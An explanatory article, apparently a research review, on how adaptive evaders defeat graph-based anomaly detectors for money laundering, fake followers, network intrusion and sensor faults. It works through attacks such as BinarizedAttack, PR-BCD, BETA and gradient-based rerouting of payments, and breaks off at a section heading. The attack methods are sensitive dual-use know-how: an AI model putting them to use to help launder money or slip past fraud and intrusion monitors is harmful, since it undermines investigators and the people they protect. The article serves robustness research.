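# Adversarial robustness of graph-based anomaly detection against adaptive evaders

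## How graph-based anomaly detection works and what it means to evade it

Graph-based anomaly detection methods find unusual behaviour in records of who dealt with whom. An analyst turns the records into a graph, whose nodes are the parties (accounts, ships, computer programs) and whose edges are the dealings between them (payments, meetings at sea, file accesses). A detector then scores each node, edge or group by how far its connections depart from normal, or by how closely they resemble known crime. Banks use such detectors against money laundering, online platforms against bought followers and fake reviews, and security teams against intruders. The survey *Graph-based Anomaly Detection and Description* (2014) defines the task broadly enough to cover all of these uses, as finding the nodes, edges or substructures that are "few and different" or that deviate significantly from the patterns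 in the rest of the graph.

Money laundering shows why connections between transactions carry information that single records lack. *Advances in Continual Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering Systems* (Deprez, Wei and colleagues, 2025) divides a typical scheme into three stages: placement, where illegal money enters the financial system; layering, where it mixes with legitimate money over many transactions; and integration, where someone spends it on legitimate purchases. Any one transfer in the layering stage can pass for ordinary business, but the chain of transfers, which a graph preserves, is harder to disguise. Because launderers keep changing their tactics, Deprez and colleagues argue that detectors need constant updating. An adaptive evader is someone who knows or learns about a detector and changes behaviour to get past it while still reaching the original goal.

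### From a payment record to an alert

Suppose an account at one bank wires $9,400 to an account at another bank at 23:10. The log gains one row with the sending bank and account, the receiving bank and account, the amount, currency, payment format and time. Research datasets also label whether each payment was laundering, which no real bank can do for every payment.

Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, describe the next steps in enough detail to follow the $9,400 through them. They worked with a synthetic IBM dataset of 5,078,345 payments among 518,573 accounts, of which 5,177 payments were laundering. Each account became a node and each payment a directed edge from sender to receiver. They removed payments from an account to itself, mostly reinvestments, from the edges and recorded them in the account's features, the list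 of numbers that describes a node. Each account had 14 features, including how many payments it made and received, the mean and spread of the amounts, and the type of owner. Each payment had 11. The amount *x* is entered as log(1 + *x*), so $9,400 becomes about 9.15 and a payment ten times larger becomes only 11.45, which keeps a few very large transfers from dominating the rest. The hour is entered as a sine and a cosine, so that 23:00 is close to midnight instead of at the far end of a scale.

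Two accounts may pay each other many times, and a graph that keeps each payment as a separate edge is called a multigraph. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026) tests its attacks on money-laundering datasets in which more than half of the connected account pairs had several payments between them, and those pairs accounted for over 91% of all payments. Merging a pair's payments into one edge discards the individual amounts and times, and with them the evidence that someone split a large sum into small transfers.

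The detector then uses the graph to score each payment, here with an estimated probability of laundering. The bank picks a threshold, every payment that scores above it raises an alert, and an investigator opens a case. According to *Network Analytics for Anti-Money Laundering* (2024), a literature review with experiments, money laundering detection happens after the fact and uses a long history of transactions, whereas credit card fraud detection requires a decision within seconds. Investigators have time to review only a small share of the bank's payments, so the threshold depends as much on staffing as on evidence.

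Recall and precision measure how well a threshold works. Recall is the share of true cases that the detector catches, and precision is the share of alerts that are true. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises both over all thresholds. A perfect detector has a PR-AUC of 1 (or 100%), while the PR-AUC of a detector that scores at random is roughly the share of true cases in the data, which is 0.001 in the IBM dataset.

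### Four families of detector

The simplest detectors use statistics of a node's immediate neighbourhood. An account's egonet consists of the account, its direct neighbours and all the edges among them, and its density is the number of edges divided by the largest number possible. If an account has ten counterparties who never deal with one another, 10 of 55 possible pairs have an edge, a density of 0.18. If all ten also deal with each other, the density is 1. Neither value is suspicious by itself (a landlord's account looks like the first case), so the detector needs a standard of comparison. OddBall, introduced in *oddball* (Akoglu, McGlohon and Faloutsos, 2010), builds on the observation that pairs of egonet features, such as the number of neighbours and the number of triangles, follow regular curves across many real graphs. It scores each node by its distance from the curve. Such scores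 take little compute, and an investigator can see what produced them. *Network Analytics for Anti-Money Laundering* reports that half of the papers in that literature rely on features that experts design by hand. The weakness of egonet features is that an account's owner controls much of the egonet.

Dense-group detectors search for blocks, which are sets of accounts with many connections to the same targets and few to anyone else. A seller of fake followers creates such a block by reusing a limited stock of accounts for many customers. *FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) introduced a detector of this kind. The journal version, *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage*, reports that the method found a block of 4,031 by 4,313 accounts in a 2009 Twitter graph, with 68% of all possible links present, or about 11.8 million. Most of the detected accounts had posted tweets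 showing that they used follower-buying services. Fraudsters can respond with camouflage, making suspicious accounts resemble honest ones by also following or reviewing honest targets, so that the block no longer stands out. Some use hijacked accounts, which already have an honest user's connections. Hooi and colleagues designed FRAUDAR because camouflage got past earlier detectors.

Random-walk methods measure how close accounts are to each other in the graph. A walker starts at account *q*. At each step it returns to *q* with probability α, or moves to one of the current account's *d* neighbours, each with probability (1 − α)/*d*. The share of time it spends at another account over a long walk is that account's personalised PageRank with respect to *q*, which is high when many short paths lead there. If *q* is a known launderer, these scores rank the other accounts by their closeness to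 *q*. The measure is also useful when no criminal is known. *Graph-based Anomaly Detection and Description* describes a method that averages the closeness between all pairs of a node's neighbours, where a low average marks a node that bridges communities with little other contact. An evader can reduce its closeness to *q* by inserting an intermediary, and one with many neighbours works better. With α = 0.15, a walker at an intermediary with 100 neighbours has a 0.85% chance of moving to any particular one.

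Graph neural networks (GNNs) replace hand-picked statistics with ones that come out of training. Each node starts with its features as a vector and repeatedly combines that vector with those of its neighbours, a procedure known as message passing. In the graph convolutional network, one of the most widely used versions, node *i* gets its next vector from

$$h_i^{\text{new}} = \sigma\left(W \sum_{j \in S_i} \frac{h_j}{\sqrt{d_i\, d_j}}\right)$$

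Here $h_j$ is the current vector of node *j*, $d_j$ is the number of edges of node *j*, and the set $S_i$ contains node *i* and its neighbours. Training sets separate weights *W* for each round. The function σ is a simple nonlinear function, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The square root shrinks the influence of accounts with thousands of counterparties. After *k* rounds, a node's vector carries information from everything within *k* steps (Bahi, 2026, *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*). A last layer turns the vectors at the two ends of a payment, often with the payment's own features, into a score. An evader can therefore alter a score through payments several steps away, but accounts outside the evader's control also affect it. Heijmans and colleagues point out that the scores of honest payments may also shift when launderers reroute money nearby.

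Research has moved towards GNNs, but methods that combine many decision trees, such as XGBoost and random forests, sometimes outperform them. In experiments by Shahbazi and colleagues, the best GNN reached a PR-AUC of 64.85%, against 38.46% for XGBoost on identical features. That GNN passed messages in both directions along each payment and updated the payments' vectors as well as the accounts'. A plainer GNN of matching capacity reached only 34.2%. *On the Effectiveness of Resampling for Supervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (Perosino, Di Chiara and Seba, 2026) compared detectors on 17 datasets with few labels and no tuning. A random forest that received averages over each node's neighbourhood had a mean PR-AUC of 33.2%, against 29.9% for the best of four GNNs. An attack that works on GNNs may therefore not work against a bank's detector, which may well be of another kind.

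### Two tasks under one name

"Graph anomaly detection" can refer to two different tasks, and a paper's title does not always make clear which. *GAD in the Wild* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for unsupervised detection, in which a model learns without labels to give each node a score, with higher scores for more anomalous nodes. Perosino and colleagues use it for supervised classification, in which detectors train on 20 labelled anomalies and 80 labelled normal nodes and then classify the rest.

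An evader has to resemble the majority to get past an unsupervised detector. With a supervised detector, it is enough to look unlike the criminals investigators have already caught, even if the scheme is quite odd. An honest customer with an unusual business may set off an unsupervised detector but not a supervised one.

Graph-based detectors can also fail when no one is attacking them. Zhou and colleagues tested nine detectors while reducing the share of anomalies, which averages more than 3% of nodes in common benchmarks. When anomalies made up only 0.1% of nodes, seven of the nine detectors had zero recall in many of the tests. On a social network of 5.8 million nodes, every detector that used the edges ran out of memory on a 48-gigabyte graphics processor, and only a baseline that ignored the graph finished. Larger machines might fix the memory problem, but it is less clear that they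 would help detectors find rare anomalies.

Supervised detectors depend on their labels, which are unreliable in this field. *Network Analytics for Anti-Money Laundering* explains that payments nobody investigated are labelled 0 in the training data, the same as honest ones. Laundering that escaped notice is therefore included as an example of normal behaviour.

Test data can also mislead. Nine of the 17 datasets that Perosino and colleagues used contain no real anomalies, so researchers inject some using a standard recipe. They either give a node the attributes of the most distant of 50 randomly drawn nodes or connect 15 nodes all to one another. Copying attributes this way tends to produce feature vectors of unusual length. When Perosino and colleagues copied from a single randomly drawn node instead, most detectors stopped finding the altered nodes. High scores on injected anomalies may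 therefore reflect the recipe more than an ability to detect crime, and a real evader would have no reason to follow the recipe.

### What the evader wants, knows and can change

A claim that a detector is robust needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. The goal limits what counts as evasion. For example, a launderer could avoid every alert by not moving any money, so changing the payment pattern counts as evasion only if the money still reaches its destination.

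An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know the detector's inner workings, to black-box, where they see at most the outcomes. An attacker without access to the detector can build a substitute, called a surrogate model, and use it to plan changes that should also work on the real one. A budget usually limits how many edges, nodes or features the attacker may change. The number of changes is only a rough measure of difficulty, because an attacker can easily redirect a payment from their own account but cannot change a stranger's payment.

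Heijmans and colleagues define the attacker's knowledge, permitted changes and budget for money laundering. Their attacker has white-box knowledge, including the trained model and which payments are illicit. The attacker may only redirect illicit payments to other accounts in the criminal group, and can't change senders, amounts or times, add or remove payments, or alter honest payments. The budget limits the fraction of illicit payments that can be redirected. They acknowledge that no real launderer has that much information and treat the setting as a worst case, which gives a cautious estimate of how the detector would hold up against weaker opponents.

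In symbols, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{\tilde{G} \in B(G,\Delta)} L\big(f_\theta(\tilde{G}),\, y\big)$$

where *G* is the original graph, $B(G,\Delta)$ is the set of graphs within reach of at most Δ changes, $f_\theta$ is the detector with parameters θ, *y* holds the true labels and *L* measures the detector's errors. Because θ stays fixed, this is an evasion attack: a change to the data that a finished detector scores. In a poisoning attack the attacker changes the data from which the detector is fitted or trained, so θ itself depends on $\tilde{G}$.

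Evasion and poisoning are harder to separate in practice than in theory. OddBall fits its curves to the same graph that it scores, so an added edge moves the node and, slightly, the curve. When a bank retrains its detector every few months, fraud that evaded the previous version enters the training data labeled as legitimate (0). Retraining can also cause what Deprez and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting, in which a model updated on new tactics gets worse at detecting old ones, so fraudsters could rotate between them.

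Random changes make a poor test because the formula takes a maximum. Suppose one in a thousand permitted reroutings would hide a given payment. A tester who tries one at random will almost always report that the detector withstood the change, while an attacker who can search all thousand will find the one that works. Random changes measure tolerance to noise, which is useful to know, but launderers choose their changes deliberately. Heijmans and colleagues ran both tests under the same restrictions and let the random version keep the best of 50 draws. The computed attack cut PR-AUC by up to a fifth, and random rerouting did much less. The attacker needed a large budget to do this much damage, since the loss stayed under 5% when at most 5% of illicit payments were rerouted.

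### How evasion looks from the alert queue

Crime is rare in these records, which makes evasion hard to notice. *TransXion* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a synthetic year of payments in which 4,641 of 3,029,170, or about 1 in 653, are laundering. A good detector for a bank with these payments might have 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that it flags one honest payment in a hundred. Evaders might then reduce recall to 70% without changing the false-positive rate.

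| | Before evasion | After evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| Laundering payments caught | 4,177 | 3,249 |
| Laundering payments missed | 464 | 1,392 |
| False alerts | 30,245 | 30,245 |
| All alerts | 34,422 | 33,494 |
| Alerts per day | 94 | 92 |
| Precision | 12.1% | 9.7% |

Flagging 1% of about three million honest payments produces more than 30,000 false alerts, however the launderers behave. When the launderers evade the detector, the number of laundering payments it misses triples, but the queue shrinks only from 94 alerts a day to 92, and the share of true alerts falls from about 12% to about 10%.

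The same arithmetic is why researchers who work with rare crimes prefer PR-AUC to the older ROC-AUC, which sets recall against the false-positive rate. By ROC-AUC, 90% recall at 1% false positives looks close to perfect. One of the GNNs that Chen and colleagues tested had a ROC-AUC of 0.97 but an average precision (a standard way to calculate PR-AUC) of 0.29 on the same payments. Yet only one of the papers that *Network Analytics for Anti-Money Laundering* covers used PR-AUC.

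A manager might still notice that investigators confirm nine cases a day instead of eleven. But a 22% fall in laundering, with recall still at 90%, would produce nearly the same queue, so the manager could conclude that laundering had fallen. A bank that sets its threshold by staffing, and sends investigators the 90 highest-scoring payments each day, would see no change in the number of alerts.

The missing information is in the payments that raised no alert. After the evasion, about 1 in 2,150 of those payments is laundering, up from 1 in 6,450, and an investigator auditing them at random would have to check about two thousand to expect to find one. Computing an attack on data with known labels and counting what goes undetected takes far less work, and most of the evidence on evasion comes from such experiments.

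## How attacks on a graph detector are computed

OddBall's score is short enough to work out by hand, so an attack on it is easy to follow. The curve behind the score relates the number of edges in a node's egonet, *E*, to its number of neighbours, *N*: typically *E* is about $CN^{\beta}$. OddBall finds *C* and β by fitting a straight line to ln *E* against ln *N* over all nodes. The exponent β is near 1 if neighbours rarely deal with one another and near 2 if most of them do. Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *BinarizedAttack*, write the score as

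$$S = \frac{\max(E,\ CN^{\beta})}{\min(E,\ CN^{\beta})}\ \ln\big(|E - CN^{\beta}| + 1\big)$$

A node exactly on the line scores zero. With *C* = 1 and β = 1.3, consider an account with 20 neighbours who all deal with each other. Its egonet has 210 edges, 20 to the neighbours and 190 among them, while the line predicts 20^1.3, or about 49.1. The score is (210/49.1) × ln(161.9), or about 21.7. If the group removes 60 of the edges among the neighbours, *E* falls to 150 and the score to about 14.1, which is still far from normal.

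Adding 50 edges works far better here than deleting 60, which an attacker could easily miss without doing the calculation. Suppose the account keeps its whole group and also starts dealing with 50 strangers who have no contact with the group or each other. *N* rises to 70 and *E* to 260, close to the 250 that the line predicts, and the score drops to about 2.5.

### The fitted line moves too

Those figures are for a fixed line, but OddBall refits the line to the altered graph. A new edge between two accounts raises *N* for both of them, and raises *E* for both and for every account that deals with both. Their points move on the plot, which shifts the fitted line. This can help an attacker. If changes elsewhere in the graph raised β from 1.3 to 1.32, the score of the account with 210 edges would drop from 21.7 to 20.4 with no change to its own egonet.

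The attacker therefore has a problem with two levels. The outer level is the choice of a graph, and the inner level is the fit that the detector makes to that graph:

$$\min_{\tilde{G} \in B(G,\Delta)}\ \sum_{i \in T} S_i(\tilde{G}, C, \beta) \quad \text{where} \quad (C, \beta) = \mathrm{Fit}(\tilde{G})$$

Here *T* is the set of nodes that the attacker wants to hide. For most detectors, every candidate graph would require a new round of training before the attacker knew how good it was. A least-squares line, however, has an exact formula:

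$$\begin{pmatrix} \ln C \\ \beta \end{pmatrix} = (X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top} \ln E$$

where row *i* of *X* is (1, ln *N_i*) and ln *E* lists the logarithms of all the edge counts. Zhu and colleagues put this formula in place of *C* and β, which leaves a single expression that depends only on the edges. They also simplify the target, minimising the squared gap between *E* and $CN^{\beta}$ during the search and using the full score only to measure the result.

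### Why edges resist gradient methods

Even with one level, the problem is hard to search. A graph of 1,000 nodes has 499,500 node pairs, and there are more than 10^95 ways to pick 20 of them to flip (adding the edge if it is absent, deleting it if present). Attacks on image classifiers use gradients to avoid this kind of search. The attacker calculates how a tiny change in each pixel affects the model's error, then shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases it.

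An attacker can only add or remove whole edges, so following the gradient can overshoot. Suppose a target's egonet has 0.4 edges more than the line predicts. The gradient indicates that removing part of an edge would narrow the gap, and removing 0.4 of one would close it. But removing a whole edge leaves the egonet 0.6 edges short, which is further from the line than before.

Zhu and colleagues use two obvious workarounds as baselines. One is a greedy search that flips the pair with the largest gradient, recalculates and repeats until the budget runs out, so the budget limits its number of steps and it never revisits an earlier flip. The other treats every pair as a number between 0 and 1, optimises those numbers and then flips the pairs whose numbers changed most, but this final rounding can ruin a good solution.

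BinarizedAttack assigns each pair of nodes a number between 0 and 1 and flips the pair, adding or removing an edge, when its number reaches 0.5. It measures the attack's success on the resulting graph, which has only whole edges, then uses the gradient to adjust the numbers. A penalty on their sum keeps the number of flips low. The algorithm runs with several penalty strengths and keeps the best graph it finds for each budget.

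Zhu and colleagues tested this on five graphs of about 1,000 nodes: two synthetic ones and samples from a blogging network, Wikipedia's internal votes and a Bitcoin platform's trust ratings. They drew 10 or 30 targets from the 50 highest-scoring nodes. Changing fewer than 2% of the edges for 10 targets, or 5% for 30, cut the targets' total score by up to 90%. The attacks changed about four edges per target in the Bitcoin graph, five in the blogging network and nine in the Wikipedia graph. Deleting edges, without adding any, lowered one Wikipedia node's score from 8.4 to 0.29. The greedy search was competitive at small budgets but less effective at larger ones. Fitting the line with methods that give outliers less weight weakened the attacks only slightly, which suggests that they worked mostly by changing the targets' own egonets rather than by moving the line.

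They also checked whether the altered graph would look odd as a whole by testing for shifts in the distributions of *N* and *E*. At their strict 1% significance level, only one run showed a shift. At the more common 5% level, every run on the Bitcoin and Wikipedia graphs showed a shift in *E*. However, a defender would need a clean copy of the graph to make this comparison.

### Transfer to other detectors

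An attacker who doesn't know which detector a bank uses needs changes that work on several. Zhu and colleagues tested graphs altered to fool OddBall on two other detectors: GAL, which is a GNN, and ReFeX, which builds features by repeatedly averaging and summing over neighbours. Changing about 2% of edges lowered the anomaly probability GAL assigned to the targets by about 25% on both the Bitcoin and Wikipedia graphs. For ReFeX, the probability fell by 33% on the Bitcoin graph and 56% on the Wikipedia graph.

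This is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks. Both detectors were trained on labels derived from OddBall's scores, so they learned to reproduce the results of the detector that the attack targeted. A 25% fall in score also may not change whether a node is flagged, since a node that drops from 0.9 to 0.68 is still above a threshold of 0.5.

In a follow-up, *From Bi-Level to One-Level*, Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2022) attack GNN detectors, a harder case because the trained weights have no exact formula. Their surrogate is a two-layer graph convolutional network without the nonlinear function between layers. Its weights can be approximated by a weighted regression with a penalty on large weights, so the two-level problem again reduces to one level. They aim to lower the detector's accuracy over the whole graph, not to hide chosen nodes, and they also test the altered graphs on six other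 GNN detectors. The data are two citation networks, with injected groups of fully connected nodes as the anomalies.

With 20 to 25% of the edges changed, the detectors' ROC-AUC fell from 0.64–0.79 to 0.48–0.67, where 0.5 is guessing. With at most 2% changed, no detector lost more than 0.07. Attacks computed on the surrogate do work against detectors it was not fitted to, but only with more edge changes than most offenders could make. On the sparser of the two networks, changes this large also visibly distorted how many neighbours nodes had.

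### From greedy attacks to relaxation

The best-known early attacks on GNNs were greedy. Nettack (2018) tries to get a single chosen node misclassified. It uses a linear surrogate model to select edge or feature changes one at a time, each time choosing the change that most reduces the model's confidence in the correct class. Metattack (2019) attacks training instead, treating the graph as a hyperparameter and computing gradients through the training process. Stronger methods have replaced both attacks, though researchers still use them as baselines.

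*Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) made the main advance by properly relaxing the problem. It replaces the yes-or-no choice of whether to flip each pair of nodes with a probability. Probabilities can change by small amounts, so the attacker can optimize them with gradients. Their sum is the expected number of flips, which the attacker can compare with the budget. In each round, the attacker first moves every probability in the direction that most increases the detector's errors. This may push some values outside the range from 0 to 1, or push the sum over the budget, so the attacker then projects them back to the closest set of values that satisfies both limits.

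Projection subtracts the same number from every value, then sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. If the budget is two flips and a gradient step leaves four pairs at 1.3, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, capping the values at 1 gives a sum of 2.7, which exceeds the budget. Subtracting 0.25 first gives 1, 0.65, 0.35 and 0, which add up to exactly 2. A simple bisection search finds the number to subtract, even when there are millions of pairs.

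After the last round, the attacker has to turn the probabilities back into a real graph. The algorithm draws many graphs at random, flipping each pair with its probability. In the example, the first pair always flips, the second flips in 65% of draws and the third in 35%. The algorithm discards draws in which all three flip, because they exceed the budget. It keeps the most damaging of the remaining graphs, so the result doesn't depend on rounding the probabilities once.

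### Scaling up with blocks

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of nodes. A citation graph of 169,000 papers fits in 23 megabytes as a list of edges, but a table with an entry for every pair takes 115 gigabytes. For a graph of 111 million papers the table would take 49 million gigabytes. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, solve this with projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), which considers only a random block of pairs at any time:

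1. Draw a block of pairs at random and set all their flip probabilities to zero.
2. Take a gradient step on the pairs in the block, then project onto the budget.
3. Drop the pairs whose probability is zero, or the lower half if fewer than half are zero, and draw new random pairs in their place.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds. Then keep the block fixed and refine its probabilities.
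5. Sample real graphs and keep the most damaging one.

PR-BCD's memory use depends on the block size, which must be larger than the attack budget. Most node pairs never enter a block, but the attack needs only enough harmful pairs to fill its budget, not the most harmful ones. On small graphs, PR-BCD did about as much damage as the full method. On the graph of 169,000 papers, training and attacking the model took less than two minutes in total.

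An attack's strength also depends on the loss it maximises. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, keeps growing as the model becomes more wrong about a node it already misclassifies, so an attack can use its budget on such nodes without causing new errors. Geisler and colleagues replaced it with losses that concentrate on correctly classified nodes close to the decision boundary. In one test, a greedy attack lowered accuracy twice as much with such a loss as with cross-entropy.

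On a graph of 2.4 million products, changing about 2% of the edges pushed the GNN's accuracy below 60%, roughly that of a model that ignores the edges. Two percent of that graph is more than a million edges, so the result is better evidence of the model's weakness than of what any one evader could do. Attacking a single node is closer to an evader's situation. On the graph of 111 million papers, a budget of a quarter of the target node's own edges changed about 90% of the attacked predictions. This single-node version of PR-BCD was slightly stronger than Nettack on a small citation graph, which Geisler and colleagues attribute to Nettack's linear surrogate.

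These tests used models that classify papers and products, and results may differ for crime detection. The method also requires a detector that is at least approximately differentiable, meaning that its score changes smoothly with small changes in its input. A random forest's score changes in steps, so an attacker would have to plan the changes on a surrogate model, and they might not work on the forest. PR-BCD finds good solutions but doesn't guarantee the best one, so a detector that withstands it might still fail against a better search.

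PR-BCD has become a standard tool. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) extends it to attacks on training data. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) applies it to a defended model on a graph of 169,000 nodes, using blocks of one million node pairs out of roughly 14 billion.

### Random walks, and the data behind the graph

In some systems the graph is a record of dealings, such as which customer reviewed which product. In others the analyst's software builds it, for example by drawing an edge between any two network connections with similar durations, protocols and other features. *Coupled-Space Attacks against Random-Walk-based Anomaly Detection* (Lai, Waniek and colleagues, 2023) studies both cases. An attacker can alter the edges directly in the first case, but only indirectly in the second, by altering the features.

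They first prove that finding the best set of edge changes is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. The proof for undirected graphs uses a walk that never restarts, where a node's share of visits is proportional to its number of edges and the least-visited nodes count as most anomalous. To hide a target, the attacker has to make *k* other nodes look more anomalous than it, and in the graph that the proof constructs, each of them must lose *k* − 1 edges. The budget of *k*(*k* − 1)/2 deletions is enough only if every deletion removes an edge between two of the *k* nodes, which requires all *k* to be connected to one another. So anyone who could always plan this attack could also find groups of *k* fully connected nodes, a problem known to be NP-hard. This hardness protects a detector very little in practice, since an evader needs only a good enough solution.

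Lai and colleagues find such solutions in two ways. One uses the exact formula for the walk's long-run visits, just as BinarizedAttack uses the formula for the line. The other updates the walk by a single step each time the attack changes the graph, which is less accurate but faster on larger graphs.

On network intrusion data, where the detector flagged the top 5% of scores, 4.5% of the targets escaped before any attack. With a budget of 40% of the targets' combined edges, 62% escaped, and with a budget of 100%, 87.5% escaped. At the full budget, adding the same number of random edges let only 8.5% escape. On a graph of papers and authors, 94% of the targets escaped at a 40% budget, but 56% had already escaped the 5% threshold without any attack. When the detector flagged the top 10%, the attack raised the share that escaped from zero to 36%.

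To attack features, the attacker first uses the edge attack to work out which edges they would change if they could. They then adjust the features of the nodes at the ends of those edges, except the targets, until the software builds a graph close to the desired one. The targets' features stay the same because an intruder's connection has to keep the properties that make it useful. In the intrusion data, the planned edge changes involved only about 1 to 6% of nodes, mostly ones with few edges.

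Lai and colleagues also tested the altered features on three detectors that use no graph. At the largest budget, the targets' anomaly scores fell by 47% on the first detector, 34% on the second and 6% on the third. The results depended heavily on the attack's objective. A version that minimised the random-walk score directly, instead of aiming for the planned graph, raised the first detector's scores by about 10% at smaller budgets.

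### Working only through the neighbours

A GNN's score for one node depends on the data of other nodes, so an attacker may be able to change the score without tampering with that node. Xaviar and Ardakanian (2025), in *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks*, test this on detectors for industrial and environmental sensors. The detector predicts each sensor's next reading from the recent readings of related sensors, and raises an alarm if the actual reading differs too much from the prediction. The target, perhaps a main water valve, is too well protected to tamper with, but the attacker can falsify the readings of up to five other sensors.

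The BETA attack starts by querying the detector and training a surrogate model on its outputs. It then uses a tool for explaining GNN decisions to find the part of the graph that most affects the target's result. If this part contains too many sensors, BETA keeps only those with the best-connected neighbours. It then uses the surrogate's gradient to shift their readings, by at most a tenth of the difference between each sensor's lowest and highest values.

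The test data came from a water treatment testbed, a water distribution testbed and air-quality sensors in Fresno, California. The measure was F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. BETA lowered the F1 of one detector by an average of 50 percentage points across the three datasets, and that of a newer detector by 36. Replacing the readings of five random sensors with random values lowered the first detector's F1 by 38 points, so that detector was already fragile. The same replacement lowered the newer detector's F1 by only 8 points, and most of BETA's effect on it came from the choice of sensors. The random values could fall anywhere in a sensor's range, while BETA could make only small changes.

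BETA can hide a real fault or trigger a false alarm, and F1 doesn't distinguish between the two. An evader mainly wants to hide faults, but the results don't show how often BETA did so. They show that protecting the critical sensor is not enough if an attacker can tamper with its neighbours.

### What the attacker is assumed to know and control

| Attack | What the attacker knows | What the attacker can change |
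|---|---|---|
| BinarizedAttack on OddBall | The whole graph and the detector | Any edge |
| PR-BCD | The whole graph, the trained model and the labels | Any edge |
| Random-walk attack on edges | All the data and the detector | Any edge |
| Random-walk attack on features | All the data and the detector | Features of selected nodes other than the targets |
| BETA | The graph, all current readings and the detector's answers to queries | Readings of a few sensors other than the target |

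Zhu et al. and Lai et al. justify their assumptions by Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should be secure even if the opponent knows how it works. That is a sensible way to test a detector, but the principle covers the design of the system, and these attackers also know the data. A launderer sees the payments of the accounts they control and perhaps some of their counterparties' dealings, but not the payments of other customers, which determine where OddBall's line lies.

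The assumption that an attacker can query the detector is just as doubtful. In BETA, the attacker can query it as many times as needed to train a surrogate. A launderer may learn only that a bank has closed an account, not which payment caused it, and loses an account each time.

Attackers can realistically control some edges, but not all. Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who can tamper with the data while the analyst collects it, which at a bank would mean falsifying the ledger. An attacker without that access cannot delete a completed payment or create one between two strangers. This limit may matter less than it seems, because Zhu and colleagues found that 94.7% of the pairs BinarizedAttack flipped in the Bitcoin graph included a target. Limiting the attack to such pairs weakened it somewhat, but it still worked. Some offenders also control many edges, such as the operator of a botnet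 (a network of hijacked computers), who can decide which of its machines communicate with each other.

The assumption that fails most clearly is that making the changes has no downside for the offender beyond using up the budget. In the OddBall example, the 60 deleted edges might be the transfers that moved the money, and none of the attacks on edges accounts for this. With the same number of changes, a launderer who still has to deliver the money would probably do less damage than in these experiments. Launderers can also open new accounts or split one payment into several, options that a simple graph leaves out.

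## Rerouting payments to hide money laundering

Most attacks on graph detectors treat two accounts as either connected or unconnected, which doesn't suit payment networks. A company may pay the same supplier every week for years, and a launderer with a similar payment history could redirect one payment and leave the rest unchanged. In October 2026, Heijmans and colleagues published the first gradient-based attack that works on individual payments, and tested it on detectors built to catch money laundering.

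### One column for each payment

Suppose account X pays account Y $4,000 in the morning and $5,400 at noon, and Y pays account Z $9,000 in the afternoon. Graphs are usually stored as an adjacency matrix, which has a row and a column for every account and a 1 wherever the row's account has paid the column's. If X redirects the morning payment to Z, the entry for X and Y stays at 1 because of the noon payment, so the change looks like an extra payment from X to Z. A matrix that counts payments would show the removal, since the entry would fall from 2 to 1. But it still wouldn't show whether the $4,000 or the $5,400 moved, and a detector that uses amounts may score those two cases quite differently.

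An incidence matrix has a row for each account and a column for each payment, with −1 for the sender and +1 for the receiver:

| | Morning, $4,000 | Noon, $5,400 | Afternoon, $9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Y | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | +1 |

Redirecting the morning payment moves the +1 in the first column from Y to Z and changes nothing else.

To search with gradients, the attack gives each payment a probability of redirection and divides that probability among the possible new receivers. If the morning payment's probability is 0.4, its column becomes −1, 0.6 and 0.4, with all of the 0.4 on Z because no other account is available. The attack then follows PR-BCD, taking gradient steps, projecting onto the budget and finally drawing whole graphs. Large networks need PR-BCD's blocks because a full table of payments and possible receivers would be too large. IBM's smallest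 laundering dataset has 5 million payments and 515,000 accounts, so its table would have 2.6 trillion entries.

The detector also has to accept a payment that sends 40% of the money to Z. *Provably Powerful Graph Neural Networks for Directed Multigraphs* (Egressy, von Niederhäusern and colleagues, 2023) introduced the design under attack. The design numbers each account's counterparties so that it can recognise repeated payments to the same one, and marks the account at the centre so that it can recognise paths leading back to it. It also passes messages both along and against the direction of payment. Egressy and colleagues prove that a network with all of these features can in theory detect any directed pattern of edges.

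That network reads payments from a list, which offers no gradient for moving part of a payment. Heijmans and colleagues therefore rewrote it as matrix products. They split the incidence matrix into $B_{\text{src}}$, which has a 1 for each payment's sender, and $B_{\text{dst}}$, which has a 1 for its receiver. In Multi-GIN, the simpler of the two versions they attacked, messages along the direction of payment follow

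$$M = \phi\left(B_{\text{src}}^{\top} H + E\right), \qquad R = B_{\text{dst}}\, M$$

where *H* holds the accounts' vectors, *E* holds the payments' vectors and φ replaces negative numbers with zero. Each payment's message combines its sender's vector with its own, and *R* adds up the messages that arrive at each account. A 0.4 in $B_{\text{dst}}$ delivers 40% of a message, so the attacker can calculate how a score responds as a payment moves from one receiver to another.

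The same rewriting should work for other designs if their output changes smoothly with the incidence matrix. *MEGA* (2024), for instance, summarises all payments from one account to another and then combines the summaries, but keeps a separate vector for each payment. Heijmans and colleagues did not attack MEGA.

### Hiding patterns in a synthetic network

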